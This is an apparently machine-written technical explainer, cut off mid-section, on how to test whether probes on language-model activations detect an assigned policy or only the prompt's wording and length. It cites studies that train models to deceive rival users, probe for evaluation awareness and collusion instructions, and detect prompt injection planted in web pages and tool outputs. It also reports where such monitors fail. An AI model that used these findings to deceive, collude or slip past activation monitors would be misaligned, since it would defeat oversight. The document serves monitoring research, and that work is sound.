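# Testing whether model activations encode an assigned policy: text, metadata and negative controls as baselines for probes

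## What an assigned policy is and how a probe looks for it

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations, without changing the model, to predict some fact about the situation, such as the grammatical role of a word or the presence of an instruction to lie. An assigned policy is a rule of behaviour that the experimenter gives the model, and a probe can be trained to predict which rule was given. Safety researchers want such probes because they might detect a bad policy before it affects the model's behaviour. But the experimenter usually gives the policy in words, and a probe that detects only those words can score as well as one that detects the policy.

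Suppose a language model acts as a purchasing agent. It receives a list of suppliers, with prices and delivery times, and places an order with one of them. In half of the runs, its system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the user's request) contains the sentence "Favour the cheapest supplier", and in the other half it contains "Favour the fastest supplier". The rest of the prompt is identical. The probe receives the agent's activations but not the prompt, and predicts which policy the agent was assigned.

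### Activations, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates every vector in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer does this:

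new h = old h + a + m

Here h is the vector at one token position. The term a comes from the attention module, which gathers information from other positions. The term m comes from a small feed-forward network, which takes old h + a as its input and works on each position separately. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

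Attention moves information between token positions. If the word "cheapest" is at position 12, the vector at position 300 can contain information about it by the middle layers.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers and produces a vector of 3,584 entries for each token at each layer, so a 1,000-token prompt yields 28,000 vectors. Anyone probing the purchasing agent must pick a layer and a position, or average over several positions, and the choice can decide the result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that use the vector at the last token to separate prompts with an evaluation framing from prompts with a deployment framing. In five models the separation peaked in the middle or later layers. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the same method worked only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest.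 A failed probe at one layer and position is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

### A linear probe and its AUROC

Most of the probes in this literature are logistic regressions:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the weighted sum of those entries, and b is a constant. The output p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the agent is under the "cheapest" policy. Suppose h has two entries, 1.2 and 0.4, and training produces weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. Then w·h + b = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = sigmoid(1.5), which is about 0.82.

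Training means searching for the w and b that push p towards 1 on "cheapest" runs and towards 0 on "fastest" runs, usually with a penalty on large weights. With 3,584 weights and a couple of hundred training runs, some w will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled, so only scores on held-out runs are informative.

The usual summary of those scores is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Take six held-out runs:

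| Policy in the prompt | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Cheapest (positive) | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Fastest (negative) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three negatives. The positive at 0.4 scores higher than the negatives at 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.6. The positive therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) A cut-off at 0.5 would classify only four of the six runs correctly, but AUROC measures the ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

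A probe score such as 0.89 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov (2021) raises this problem in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's first years, by asking whether a made-up score of 87.8 is high or low and what it should be compared with. The problem first came up with linguistic labels. From 2015 on, researchers trained classifiers to recover grammatical properties from word vectors and hidden states, and often took a high score as a sign that the model had learned the property. Some of them then ran the same classifiers on randomised versions of the models and found that even random features held a lot of decodable information. Baselines matter even more for assigned policies, because the experimenter often writes the label directly into the input.

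### Two ways to assign a policy

An easy way to assign a policy is through the prompt. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a standard recipe for deception probes. One system prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's response under both prompts, average the residual-stream vectors over the response tokens, and train a logistic regression to predict which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot detect whether the finished statement is true.

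For a fixed model, the activations are a function of the text, so under this arrangement they can't contain any information about the label that the text lacks. They can hold the same information in a more convenient form, such as one in which a single linear rule covers many different wordings.

Training puts the policy in the weights. One could fine-tune one copy of the purchasing agent on orders that go to the cheapest supplier and another on orders that go to the fastest, then show both the same prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) assigns one policy both by instruction and by training. In its game, the system prompt contains a secret bit, and a user who is either an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. The policy is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Some models get a directive to deceive rivals. Others get no such directive and learn from rewards. With an ally,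 a true answer earns +1 and a false one −1; with a rival, a false answer earns +1.5 and a true one −2.

If the trained copies read identical neutral prompts, the words of the prompt can't explain a probe's success. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tries to recover fine-tuning objectives as verbal descriptions, uses neutral prompts for this reason. They never mention the secret word that training put into the model. But two fine-tuned copies are different models, so a probe may tell them apart by any trace that training left. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that linear probes could identify the hidden concept of a fine-tuned model with near-perfect accuracy, including on off-topic text. The paper interprets this as a persistent mark on the model and warns against concluding that the model was using the concept at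 the time. That interpretation seems right, because a probe that can tell copy A of the purchasing agent from copy B while both are writing about the weather has probably learned to recognise the copy.

### What the label records

A construction label records what the experimenter built into an example, while a behavioural label records what the model then did. For the purchasing agent, the first might record that the prompt contained an instruction to choose the cheapest supplier, and the second that the agent ordered from that supplier. If the agent doesn't follow the instruction, the labels differ.

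A summary can easily blur the difference between what a model was told to do and what it did. The LessWrong post *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* describes a probe on 200 prompts, half of which instruct an agent to collude with others. A positive label means the agent received that instruction, whether or not it colluded, and the post acknowledges that some "colluders" may have behaved just like the honest agents. Li and colleagues label a step positive when it contains a planted malicious instruction, not when the attack succeeds. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses both kinds of label. It labels instructed responses by their system prompt and spontaneous ones by a second language model's judgment of the answer.

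How far do the two labels overlap? For a design with two instructions in equal numbers and only two possible outcomes, Jayabahu gives an exact formula, which needs no probe at all. Restated for the purchasing agent, and restricted to runs where the cheapest supplier isn't also the fastest:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − F) + C]

C is the share of "cheapest" runs in which the agent buys from the cheapest supplier, and F is the same share for "fastest" runs. If C is 0.95 and F is 0.25, the labels agree on 85% of runs.

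In Jayabahu's measurements, agreement between the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" covers almost the whole range, from 0.519 to 1. With the default instructions, Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest one and always lied under the deceptive one, so agreement was 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives 0.785. With only a hint in place of the instruction, Gemma lied in 3.8% of cases and agreement fell to 0.519. When agreement is 1, the two labels are identical throughout the data, so no score on that data can show which of them the probe has learned.

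### Four things a successful probe might be reading

Suppose the purchasing-agent probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out runs. At least four different things could be behind it:

- the words of the instruction, "cheapest" or "fastest", or a trace of them further along in the text
- an incidental difference between the two conditions, such as length or format
- a representation of the policy that stays put when someone rewords the instruction
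- the decision that the policy produces, for example "order from supplier B"

The obvious way to stop a probe from detecting the prompt's wording is to exclude the prompt's tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for its honesty probe because the system prompt contains the label, which would make detection trivial. Excluding these tokens helps less than it appears to, because attention carries information from them to the tokens that remain. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompt pairs, fact sets, layers and choices of response tokens, and the prompt pair alone explained 70.6% of the variance in performance on separate deception datasets. They take this as a sign that the probes capture the intent to deceive, but one would expect roughly the same dependence on the prompt pair if the probes partly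 detected wording.

Prompts are hard to match, so they often differ in incidental ways. If the "fastest" instruction were two tokens longer, every later token would shift by two positions, and a probe could learn the shift. Li and colleagues point out that in ordinary comparisons of clean and attacked inputs, length, position and surface statistics all change at once, so a probe can easily learn to use them.

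If a model's activations represent the policy itself, a probe trained on "Favour the cheapest supplier" should also work on "Keep spending as low as you can". But a probe may not transfer to a new wording. When Jayabahu trained probes for the presence of a deceptive instruction on four wordings and tested them on a fifth, the AUROC ranged from 0.404 (worse than chance) to 1.000 (perfect), depending on the wording and the layer.

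In the purchasing example, the decision can be separated from the policy by using a list where one supplier is both cheapest and fastest. Both policies then lead to the same order, so a probe that still tells the conditions apart can't be relying on the order. Probe results can also depend on when the activations are read. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes for a model's decision to intervene or abstain. Before the model had reasoned about the case, the probes did only modestly better than a classifier trained on the input text, but after the reasoning they did much better. The paper concludes that information about the decision builds up during reasoning. However, if the reasoning text already states the decision and the text classifier had only the prompt, that may explain some of the gap.

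Which of these readings is good enough depends on what the probe is for. A probe that reads the decision is enough to block a bad order, but finding a hidden policy under unfamiliar wording requires one that reads the model's representation of the policy. Whether the model uses that representation is a separate question.

Three kinds of comparison help distinguish the readings. A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the text but none of the probed model's activations, and it measures how well the words alone predict the label. A metadata-only baseline measures how well facts such as prompt length, step number or template predict the label without the wording. A negative control tests whether the probe still scores high when the policy signal is absent by design. Control tasks are related, but they assign labels at random to measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

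## Text-only baselines

For the purchasing agent, the text-only baseline can be as simple as a search for the word "cheapest". This search labels every run correctly, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 does slightly worse than the baseline. Most experiments are harder to judge because their prompts come in many wordings, or because the policy follows only from several sentences taken together. The baseline's score then depends heavily on how well its classifier handles language.

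### Building the baseline

A text-only baseline should use the text from the start of the prompt up to the token where the activation was saved. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ended each text at the exact character the model had reached at that point. A shorter text would leave out words that the probe could draw on, and a longer one would include words that the model hadn't yet processed.

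A classifier needs numbers, so the next step turns each text into a list of features. A common choice is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives every word in the vocabulary one number per text:

tf-idf(w, d) = tf(w, d) × ln(N / df(w))

Here tf(w, d) counts how often word w occurs in text d, N is the number of training texts, and df(w) is the number of training texts that contain w. Take 200 training runs of the purchasing agent. The word "supplier" occurs in all 200, so its factor is ln(1) = 0 and it drops out. "Cheapest" occurs in 100 of them, which gives ln(2), about 0.69, per occurrence. The name of a supplier who turns up in only two runs gets ln(100), about 4.6. (Software packages usually add smoothing terms, so that a word found everywhere keeps a small weight.)

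The researcher then fits a logistic regression to these features. This is the same kind of classifier as the probe, with word features in place of activations, and it must use the same labels, training runs and held-out runs. The vocabulary and the counts df(w) must come from the training runs only. The text classifier also needs tuning comparable to the probe's. Jung and colleagues could choose among 64 layers for their probes on two of their models, so a text classifier tried once with default settings would be at a disadvantage.

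The last step compares the two scores on the same held-out runs with the same metric, ideally with a confidence interval for the difference.

### Stronger and weaker text readers

Word counts ignore order, so a word-count classifier gives the same score to "Favour the cheapest supplier, not the fastest" and "Favour the fastest supplier, not the cheapest". Adding pairs of adjacent words separates the two sentences, since only the first contains "cheapest supplier". Adding short character sequences lets the classifier apply what it learns from "cheap" to "cheaper" and "cheapest", because all three contain "cheap". But none of these features connects "cheapest" with "economical" unless both words occur in the training data.

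A sentence-embedding baseline fits the logistic regression to vectors from a separate neural network already trained on large amounts of text. The network turns each passage into one vector, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. This removes one unfairness in the comparison, because a probe benefits from everything the probed model learned in pretraining, while a word-count classifier learns only from perhaps a few hundred labelled examples. However, a single vector for a long transcript can omit the information in one clause.

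One can also give a language model the text and ask which policy the agent received. How well this works depends on the model and the prompt. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested the approach on a different label, the external capabilities a user's query requires, such as a search for outside information or a change to a booking. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a description of the labels and four worked examples. The models labelled between 54% and 69% of the test queries fully correctly, while a word-count classifier trained on 1,600 labelled queries reached 83%. A fine-tuned or much larger language model would give a better idea of how well the label can be predicted from text.

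The choice of text classifier matters because a weaker baseline makes the probe's lead larger. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tried several text classifiers for the label "safe or unsafe request". On one set of prompts, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.908. Prompt length alone reached 0.508, single words 0.679, single words plus word pairs 0.680, and character sequences 0.728. The probe's lead is therefore 0.40 over prompt length, 0.23 over either word-based classifier, and 0.18 over character sequences. Tsatsos rightly reports the comparison with the best of these baselines.

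### Which text the baseline gets

"The text" can mean at least three different things, and each answers a different question.

One text-only baseline uses everything the model read before the probed token, including the system prompt, the user's request, tool results and the model's own output. Once the purchasing agent has written "I should look for the lowest price", that sentence is input for every later token. This baseline tests whether someone with the full transcript, but no access to the model's internals, could have known the label.

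One baseline receives **the input without the assigning instruction**, such as "Favour the cheapest supplier", to test whether anything else in the prompt reveals the policy. If the experimenter happened to pair the "fastest" instruction with lists of perishable goods, this baseline would score above chance, and the probe could be exploiting the same leak. A probe that beats this baseline proves little, because the probed tokens had access through attention to the instruction that the baseline lacks.

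The **output-only baseline** gives the classifier only what the agent wrote and did. It addresses the practical question of whether an overseer who doesn't know the agent's instructions could infer the policy from its behavior. The finished output also contains tokens that come after the probed token, so this baseline may beat a probe just because its input includes the final order.

The same probe can beat one text baseline and lose to another, depending on which text the baseline uses. Take the agent from the previous section, which buys from the cheapest supplier in 95% of "cheapest" runs and 25% of "fastest" runs, and suppose that its order form records whether the chosen supplier was the cheapest. A classifier trained on the full transcript gets an AUROC of 1. One trained on only the prompt, with the instruction removed, gets 0.5 if the rest of the prompt is identical across runs. One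 trained on only the order form gets 0.85. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 scores below the first classifier and above the other two, so an experimenter who reports only that "the probe beat a text baseline" could be reporting a trivial result.

### Why activations can't hold more than the full text

There is a short proof of the earlier point that a fixed model's activations can't add information to the text. Let X be the text up to the probed token, H the activations and Y the policy label. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. One can split the information that X and H jointly carry about Y in two ways:

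I(Y; X,H) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;H | X)

I(Y; X,H) = I(Y;H) + I(Y;X | H)

The vertical bar means "given". Anyone who has the text can run the model and compute the activations, so H adds nothing to X, and I(Y;H | X) is zero. Setting the two lines equal then gives:

I(Y;H) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X | H) ≤ I(Y;X)

The inequality holds because the conditional mutual information I(Y;X | H) can't be negative. If two policies are equally common, Y has one bit of entropy. A prompt that states the policy outright contains that full bit of information about Y, and no activation vector can contain more.

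Running the model on a text and applying the probe to the resulting activations is itself a way to classify text, so the best possible text classifier is at least as good as the probe.

The limit holds only if X includes everything the model read, including formatting markers, and the model is the same under both policies. It therefore doesn't cover policies assigned by training.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this argument to grammatical labels and extend it. They make the mild assumption that no two sentences produce identical activations, so one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations for a whole sentence then hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. The proof does not depend on how well the network performs, so it would generally apply to a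 network with random weights too. The paper concludes that researchers should ask how easily they can extract information about syntax from the activations, and that it makes little sense to ask how much the activations contain.

### Where a probe's lead comes from

Probes do beat text classifiers on real data. To see how, measure both by their average log loss, the penalty that logistic regression minimises. Each classifier's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for its input by some amount, its shortfall. Pimentel and colleagues work out the difference for two kinds of word vector, and the same bookkeeping for text and activations gives:

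text loss − probe loss = [I(Y;H) − I(Y;X)] + text shortfall − probe shortfall

The bracketed term is zero or negative, so if the test set is large enough to rule out chance, any lead the probe has comes entirely from the text classifier's larger shortfall.

If a probe does worse than a text baseline, that is equally poor evidence that the activations lack the information. Pimentel and colleagues compared how well a word's part of speech could be predicted in eleven languages from two kinds of vectors: the activations of BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, and fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about the part of speech, since one could in principle recover the word from them. Yet BERT did worse in six of the eleven languages, in Turkish by 4.2% of the total uncertainty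 about the part of speech. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited training data.

Is there a quantity that a probe's win does measure? Pimentel and colleagues knew of no formal definition of ease of extraction, with a possible exception in the work of Xu and colleagues (2020). Their idea, usable information, counts only what a limited set of classifiers can get out. Let V be the permitted set, for example all logistic regressions:

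usable information = loss_V(Y) − loss_V(Y | input)

The first term is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in V can achieve without the input, and the second is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the input can increase this difference, which is impossible for mutual information.

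In a variant of the purchasing agent example, the prompt first names a rule, "cheapest" or "fastest", and then adds either "Follow this rule" or "Follow the other rule". All four combinations are equally common, and the label is the resulting policy. Each word occurs equally often under both policies, so a logistic regression on single-word counts has no usable information and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although any human reader could work out the answer. If the model combines the two lines and represents the result along one direction of its activations, a linear probe recovers the full bit of label information. The probe's advantage over the word counts then shows that the model has combined the two lines. But a text classifier with features for combinations of words would also recover the label and match the probe.

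If a probe outperforms a text-only baseline, the label is easier to extract from the activations than from the text with the classifiers the researcher chose. That may be enough for a monitor that needs little compute. But the result can be strong evidence that the model represents a policy only if the text classifier was strong.

### Test sets with misleading words

Four comparisons from 2026 show how probes perform against text-only baselines. None uses an assigned policy as its label, so they are more relevant to the method than to policies.

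Test examples whose words suggest the wrong label can make a comparison between probes and text-only baselines more informative. Choo and colleagues gave each query three yes-or-no labels: whether answering it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. Their probes used the activations at the last prompt token. They built a main test set of 920 queries and another set of 220 with misleading cues. One misleading query contains the statement that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, followed by a question about how many it lists. The title suggests a look-up in a live inventory, but the answer is in the query.

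The table gives the percentage of queries with all three labels correct. The ranges cover the four models.

| Method | Main test set | Misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings (E5) | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Probes | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |

The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 7–9 points to 20–24 points. This supports Choo and colleagues' conclusion that the probes capture more than the cues these classifiers use. But the probes also lost 30 to 34 points, so misleading words evidently affect them too.

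The table omits one text reader, Claude Sonnet 5. To screen the 220 queries, the researchers had it predict the labels from the text without seeing the proposed answers, and they kept only queries that passed. It had therefore presumably labelled all 220 correctly before the comparison began. It would be unfair to count that as a score, because its answers helped select the queries, but it does show that a good enough reader could infer the labels from the text.

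Tsatsos used the XSTest benchmark, in which the same alarming words occur in both the 250 safe and the 200 unsafe requests. For instance, one request is about killing a Python process and another is about killing a person. The labels mark what a well-behaved model should refuse, which may differ from what any model did refuse. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and always tested them on a prompt type absent from training, together with its unsafe counterpart. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the character-sequence classifier, and outperformed it in all eight test rounds for every model.

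Tsatsos also tested the same classifiers, still trained on XSTest, on a second benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The text classifier's score fell to 0.640 and the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over the text classifier shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign requests as unsafe. With XSTest alone, the probes would have looked far better at telling real harm from alarming words. Tsatsos concludes that they partly respond to the appearance of harm.

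### A strong reader with the same cut-off

Neither set of probes was compared with a strong text-only baseline given exactly the same text as the model. Jung and colleagues come closest. They had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each and used a language model to mark the main events. Their probes used activations from the end of one event to predict the type of a later event that the model had not yet started to write: a change within a character, between characters, or in the story's world.

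For the text baselines, Jung and colleagues fed the story up to the same character into a modern embedding model, gemini-embedding-2. They chose vectors of 3,072 entries, the largest size available, to bring them closer in size to the activations. One baseline embedded the whole story so far, and the other embedded it in pieces and averaged the results. The text included what the model had written, as it should. The inequality applies here even though the label lies in the future, because the model picks each word partly at random and its activations can't contain random choices it hasn't made yet.

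The metric was average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks positive examples near the top. A classifier that gives every example the same score has an average precision equal to the share of positive examples. For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, beating the better of the two text baselines by 0.04 to 0.09 in all four models. From the second event onwards, the probes had no significant lead over both baselines.

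The probes beat the constant-score classifier for at least four events ahead in every model, probably because the story so far makes some kinds of later event more likely. An embedding of the story seems to capture this about as well as the activations do. Without the text baselines, one could easily have reported that the models anticipate the story four events ahead. For the next event, the probes do beat the text baselines, but that lead may shrink with better ones. In three of the four models, an embedding of only the last three sentences did better than either main baseline, though still worse than the probe. Jung and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only over the text representations they tested, and leave open whether the text itself holds the same information.

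### A near tie

In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), linear probes on Qwen3-8B barely beat a text-only baseline. The study uses an agent that moves files, some of which are locked. The first message lists every lock. Later, a background job switches a random file between locked and unlocked and names the file, but does not report whether it is now locked. The label is whether a file is currently locked, which the history always determines. With the model's written reasoning switched off, the probes reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on locked and unlocked files) of 0.79, and a TF-IDF classifier, which uses weighted word counts, reached 0.77.

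The overall scores combine two kinds of case with very different results. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.97, depending on the file and the layer, when nothing had changed since the history last stated the lock. They scored between 0.47 and 0.69 when a switch had made the stated value out of date. The TF-IDF classifier also failed on these out-of-date cases. Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that differ only in a file's opening lock value, followed by one switch, and the classifier never ranked a pair according to the current lock.

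This has the same structure as "Follow the other rule", because the answer depends on a stated value and on whether something later reversed it. A probe could have clearly beaten word counts here if the model had worked out the current state and held it in a form a linear classifier can read. The probe mostly didn't, which suggests the model had not done so. The tie is therefore more informative than the scores alone (0.79 and 0.77), but only because the researchers separated the cases that word counts can solve from those they can't.

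### Methods that put activations into words

Some newer methods replace the probe with a second language model that receives the activations and describes them in ordinary language. A fluent description is more persuasive than an AUROC, so it needs a text baseline at least as much. The obvious baseline is to give the second model the original text instead of the activations and ask it the same question.

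In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that give a model's activations to a second model with a baseline model that read only the text. Patchscopes inserts a single activation vector into the second model's own processing. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the second model to answer questions about all the vectors of one layer. The task was to name a fact about something mentioned in the text, such as the currency of a country. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. The scoring somewhat favoured the activation methods, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens and the text-only model tended to be wordier.

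The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answered the questions from the reconstruction. On the currency questions, this worked as well as LIT, with 79% correct. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a method to succeed by recovering the prompt's content. If such a method outputs that the purchasing agent "is trying to save money", the first thing to check is whether the second model would give the same answer from the transcript.

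Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also tested facts that the input text could not supply. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, with invented countries, foods and games, then probed it with texts that named a person but not the answer. Both activation methods scored zero on all six attributes. When they also trained the second model on the biographies, it began to answer correctly. But it still answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly when the target model had never learned the biographies, so those answers must have come from the second model's own training.

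## Metadata-only baselines

A classifier can sometimes recover the assigned policy from metadata alone, meaning facts about a run that one could record without reading its text. For the purchasing agent, these include the prompt's length in tokens, the current step number, the horizon (the total number of steps in the task), the template that generated the prompt, the scenario it describes, and the position of the token where the researcher saved the activations. A metadata-only baseline uses only such facts, with the same labels and runs as the probe.

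A text-only baseline can easily miss metadata cues such as text length. For example, software packages usually rescale each text's TF-IDF vector to a standard size, which discards most of the information about the text's length.

### How length gets into activations

Attention can make activations depend on length. If an attention module spreads its weight evenly over all n tokens up to the current one, the first token contributes 1/n of the total, which is 0.00333 at position 300 and 0.00325 at position 308. The difference is tiny, but it recurs in every run, and a linear probe can give it a large weight.

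Activations also contain information about the length of text the model hasn't written yet. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's answer from the activations at the last prompt token. On natural-language datasets, the probes' average error was 57% to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, guessing the median was off by 58.7 tokens on average, a regression on prompt length and word features was off by 50.5, and the probe was off by 42.3. Surface features of the prompt alone therefore gave about half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

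If the "fastest" policy makes the purchasing agent write longer justifications, a probe could detect the expected output length even when the two prompts are equally long. A baseline that uses only prompt length would miss this, so it's also worth checking how well the length of the finished output predicts the policy.

### Eight extra tokens

Suppose one instruction is still "Favour the cheapest supplier", but the other is now "Favour the fastest supplier, even if it costs a little more". If each word and comma is one token, the second is eight tokens longer. If the rest of the prompt is the same in every run, all "cheapest" prompts might have 300 tokens and all "fastest" prompts 308. The rule "more than 304 tokens means fastest" then labels every run correctly and has an AUROC of 1.

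Supplier lists of varying length blur the difference. If prompt lengths follow a normal distribution under each policy, with the same standard deviation s, then length alone gives:

AUROC = Φ(8 / (s√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 4 tokens the AUROC is 0.92, and with s = 40 it is 0.56.

The lower figure may be falsely reassuring. If the supplier list comes after the instruction and the text before the list is otherwise fixed, the list's first token is always eight positions later under the "fastest" policy, however long the list is. Position alone would still separate the policies perfectly for a probe at that token, so the baseline needs to include the probed token's position as well as the total length.

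Instructions of equal length avoid the problem. The researcher has to count tokens with the probed model's tokenizer, because sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

### The computer-use study

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li and colleagues' study of a computer-use agent, a metadata baseline beats the probe on two of three tests. The study is about indirect prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a web page or tool result for an agent to read. The label is whether the current step contains a planted instruction, not an assigned policy.

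The data come from 80 recorded tasks in Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark. The tasks have 3 to 24 steps each and 726 steps in total. At every step the model received the correct screenshot and the correct earlier actions, whatever it would have done itself, so the researchers could replay the same step with and without an attack. They attacked one step per task on each of three surfaces:

- a visible banner on the screenshot
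- text in the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that screen readers use
- text in the output of a tool

Each surface had five attack wordings and three positions. The researchers trained the probes on 48 tasks, validated them on 12 and tested them on the remaining 20, which gave about 20 attacked and 200 clean test steps per surface. The probe received 107,520 numbers per step, taken from six layers and five choices of tokens.

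The metadata classifier was a logistic regression on four numbers: the step number, the horizon, the prompt length, and the difference in prompt length between the step and its clean version.

| Surface | Probe AUROC | Metadata AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Visible banner | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility tree | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool output | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The two perfect scores come from the fourth number, the length difference. It is zero for a clean step and positive when any text is added, so a threshold just above zero separates the classes. A banner on the screenshot adds almost no tokens, so the length difference does not help there.

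The length difference can be computed only in paired data, where the researchers built each attacked step from a clean one. Someone monitoring a real agent has a single prompt and no clean version to compare it with. The probe didn't have the clean version either. The earlier proof that activations can't contain more information than the text doesn't rule out or explain a probe doing worse than this baseline, because the length difference isn't a function of the text the model read.

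Li and colleagues therefore treat a perfect metadata score as a warning about the dataset and advise against presenting their four-number classifier as a usable detector. For ordinary logs, they recommend leaving out the difference and using the step number, horizon and prompt length. Those three numbers would also be a fairer baseline for the probe.

To test whether the probes on the two text surfaces used length, Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length. Probes trained on the attacks had AUROCs of only 0.355 and 0.362 for ranking malicious steps above their harmless counterparts, so they clearly hadn't learned to single out malicious content. But a probe that responded to any added text should rank the harmless insertions above clean steps, and here the AUROCs were 0.440 and 0.558, close to chance. These results are hard to reconcile, and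 since the lengths matched only approximately and the test set was small, it remains unclear what the probes detected.

On the banner surface, the four numbers perform far worse than the probe. The researchers then tried another metadata classifier, which dropped the length difference and added indicators for the attack's wording and position. It reached 1.000 on the banners as well, but only an attacked step has an attack wording, so these indicators reveal the label.

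A sensible rule is to include a field only if someone could fill it in without knowing the label. Prompt length meets this rule, but a template identifier does so only if both policies use the same templates. The gap between the metadata baseline's 0.614 and the banner probe's 0.998 shows that the probe used more than length and step number. The additional signal might have been only the presence of a banner, which Li and colleagues tested with visual controls.

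### When length is a reasonable predictor

Length can also predict a label because of what the label means. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) probes for the need to condense older context ("compression") and the need for evidence no longer in the active context ("recall"). Both needs arise as an agent's history grows. A language model labelled 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs, so the labels record an annotator's judgment rather than an assigned policy. The researchers kept all runs on the same question on one side of the train-test split and probed Qwen3.5-9B's activations at the last input token.

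| Input to the classifier | Compression AUROC | Recall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length and turn number | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Length, turn number and last tool type | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Weighted word counts, recent context | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Activations | 0.831 | 0.765 |

For compression, the probe scores 0.07 higher than the metadata baseline. This lead is fairly modest, since the standard deviations across the five data splits are 0.036 for the probe and 0.056 for the metadata. A compression probe on activations after the model's fourth block scored 0.757, nearly the same as the metadata baseline. That probe may have had little information beyond length to use, although similar scores don't prove it.

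For recall, by contrast, metadata barely beat chance, while the probe at the fourth block already reached 0.722. The recall probe must therefore use something other than length, turn number or tool type. It is less certain whether it uses more than the text, because the word-count classifier received only the recent context, while the probe's activations came from the full context.

Some inputs also contained a note about the number of tokens in the context. Removing these notes lowered the linear probes' scores only slightly, from 0.836 to 0.831 for compression and from 0.774 to 0.765 for recall. The probes evidently didn't depend on the notes, but they could still have gotten the length from position.

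### Removing length by regression

A metadata classifier can't measure how much a probe relies on length. For that, researchers often try to remove length from the activations and train the probe again:

h' = h − (a + b·length)

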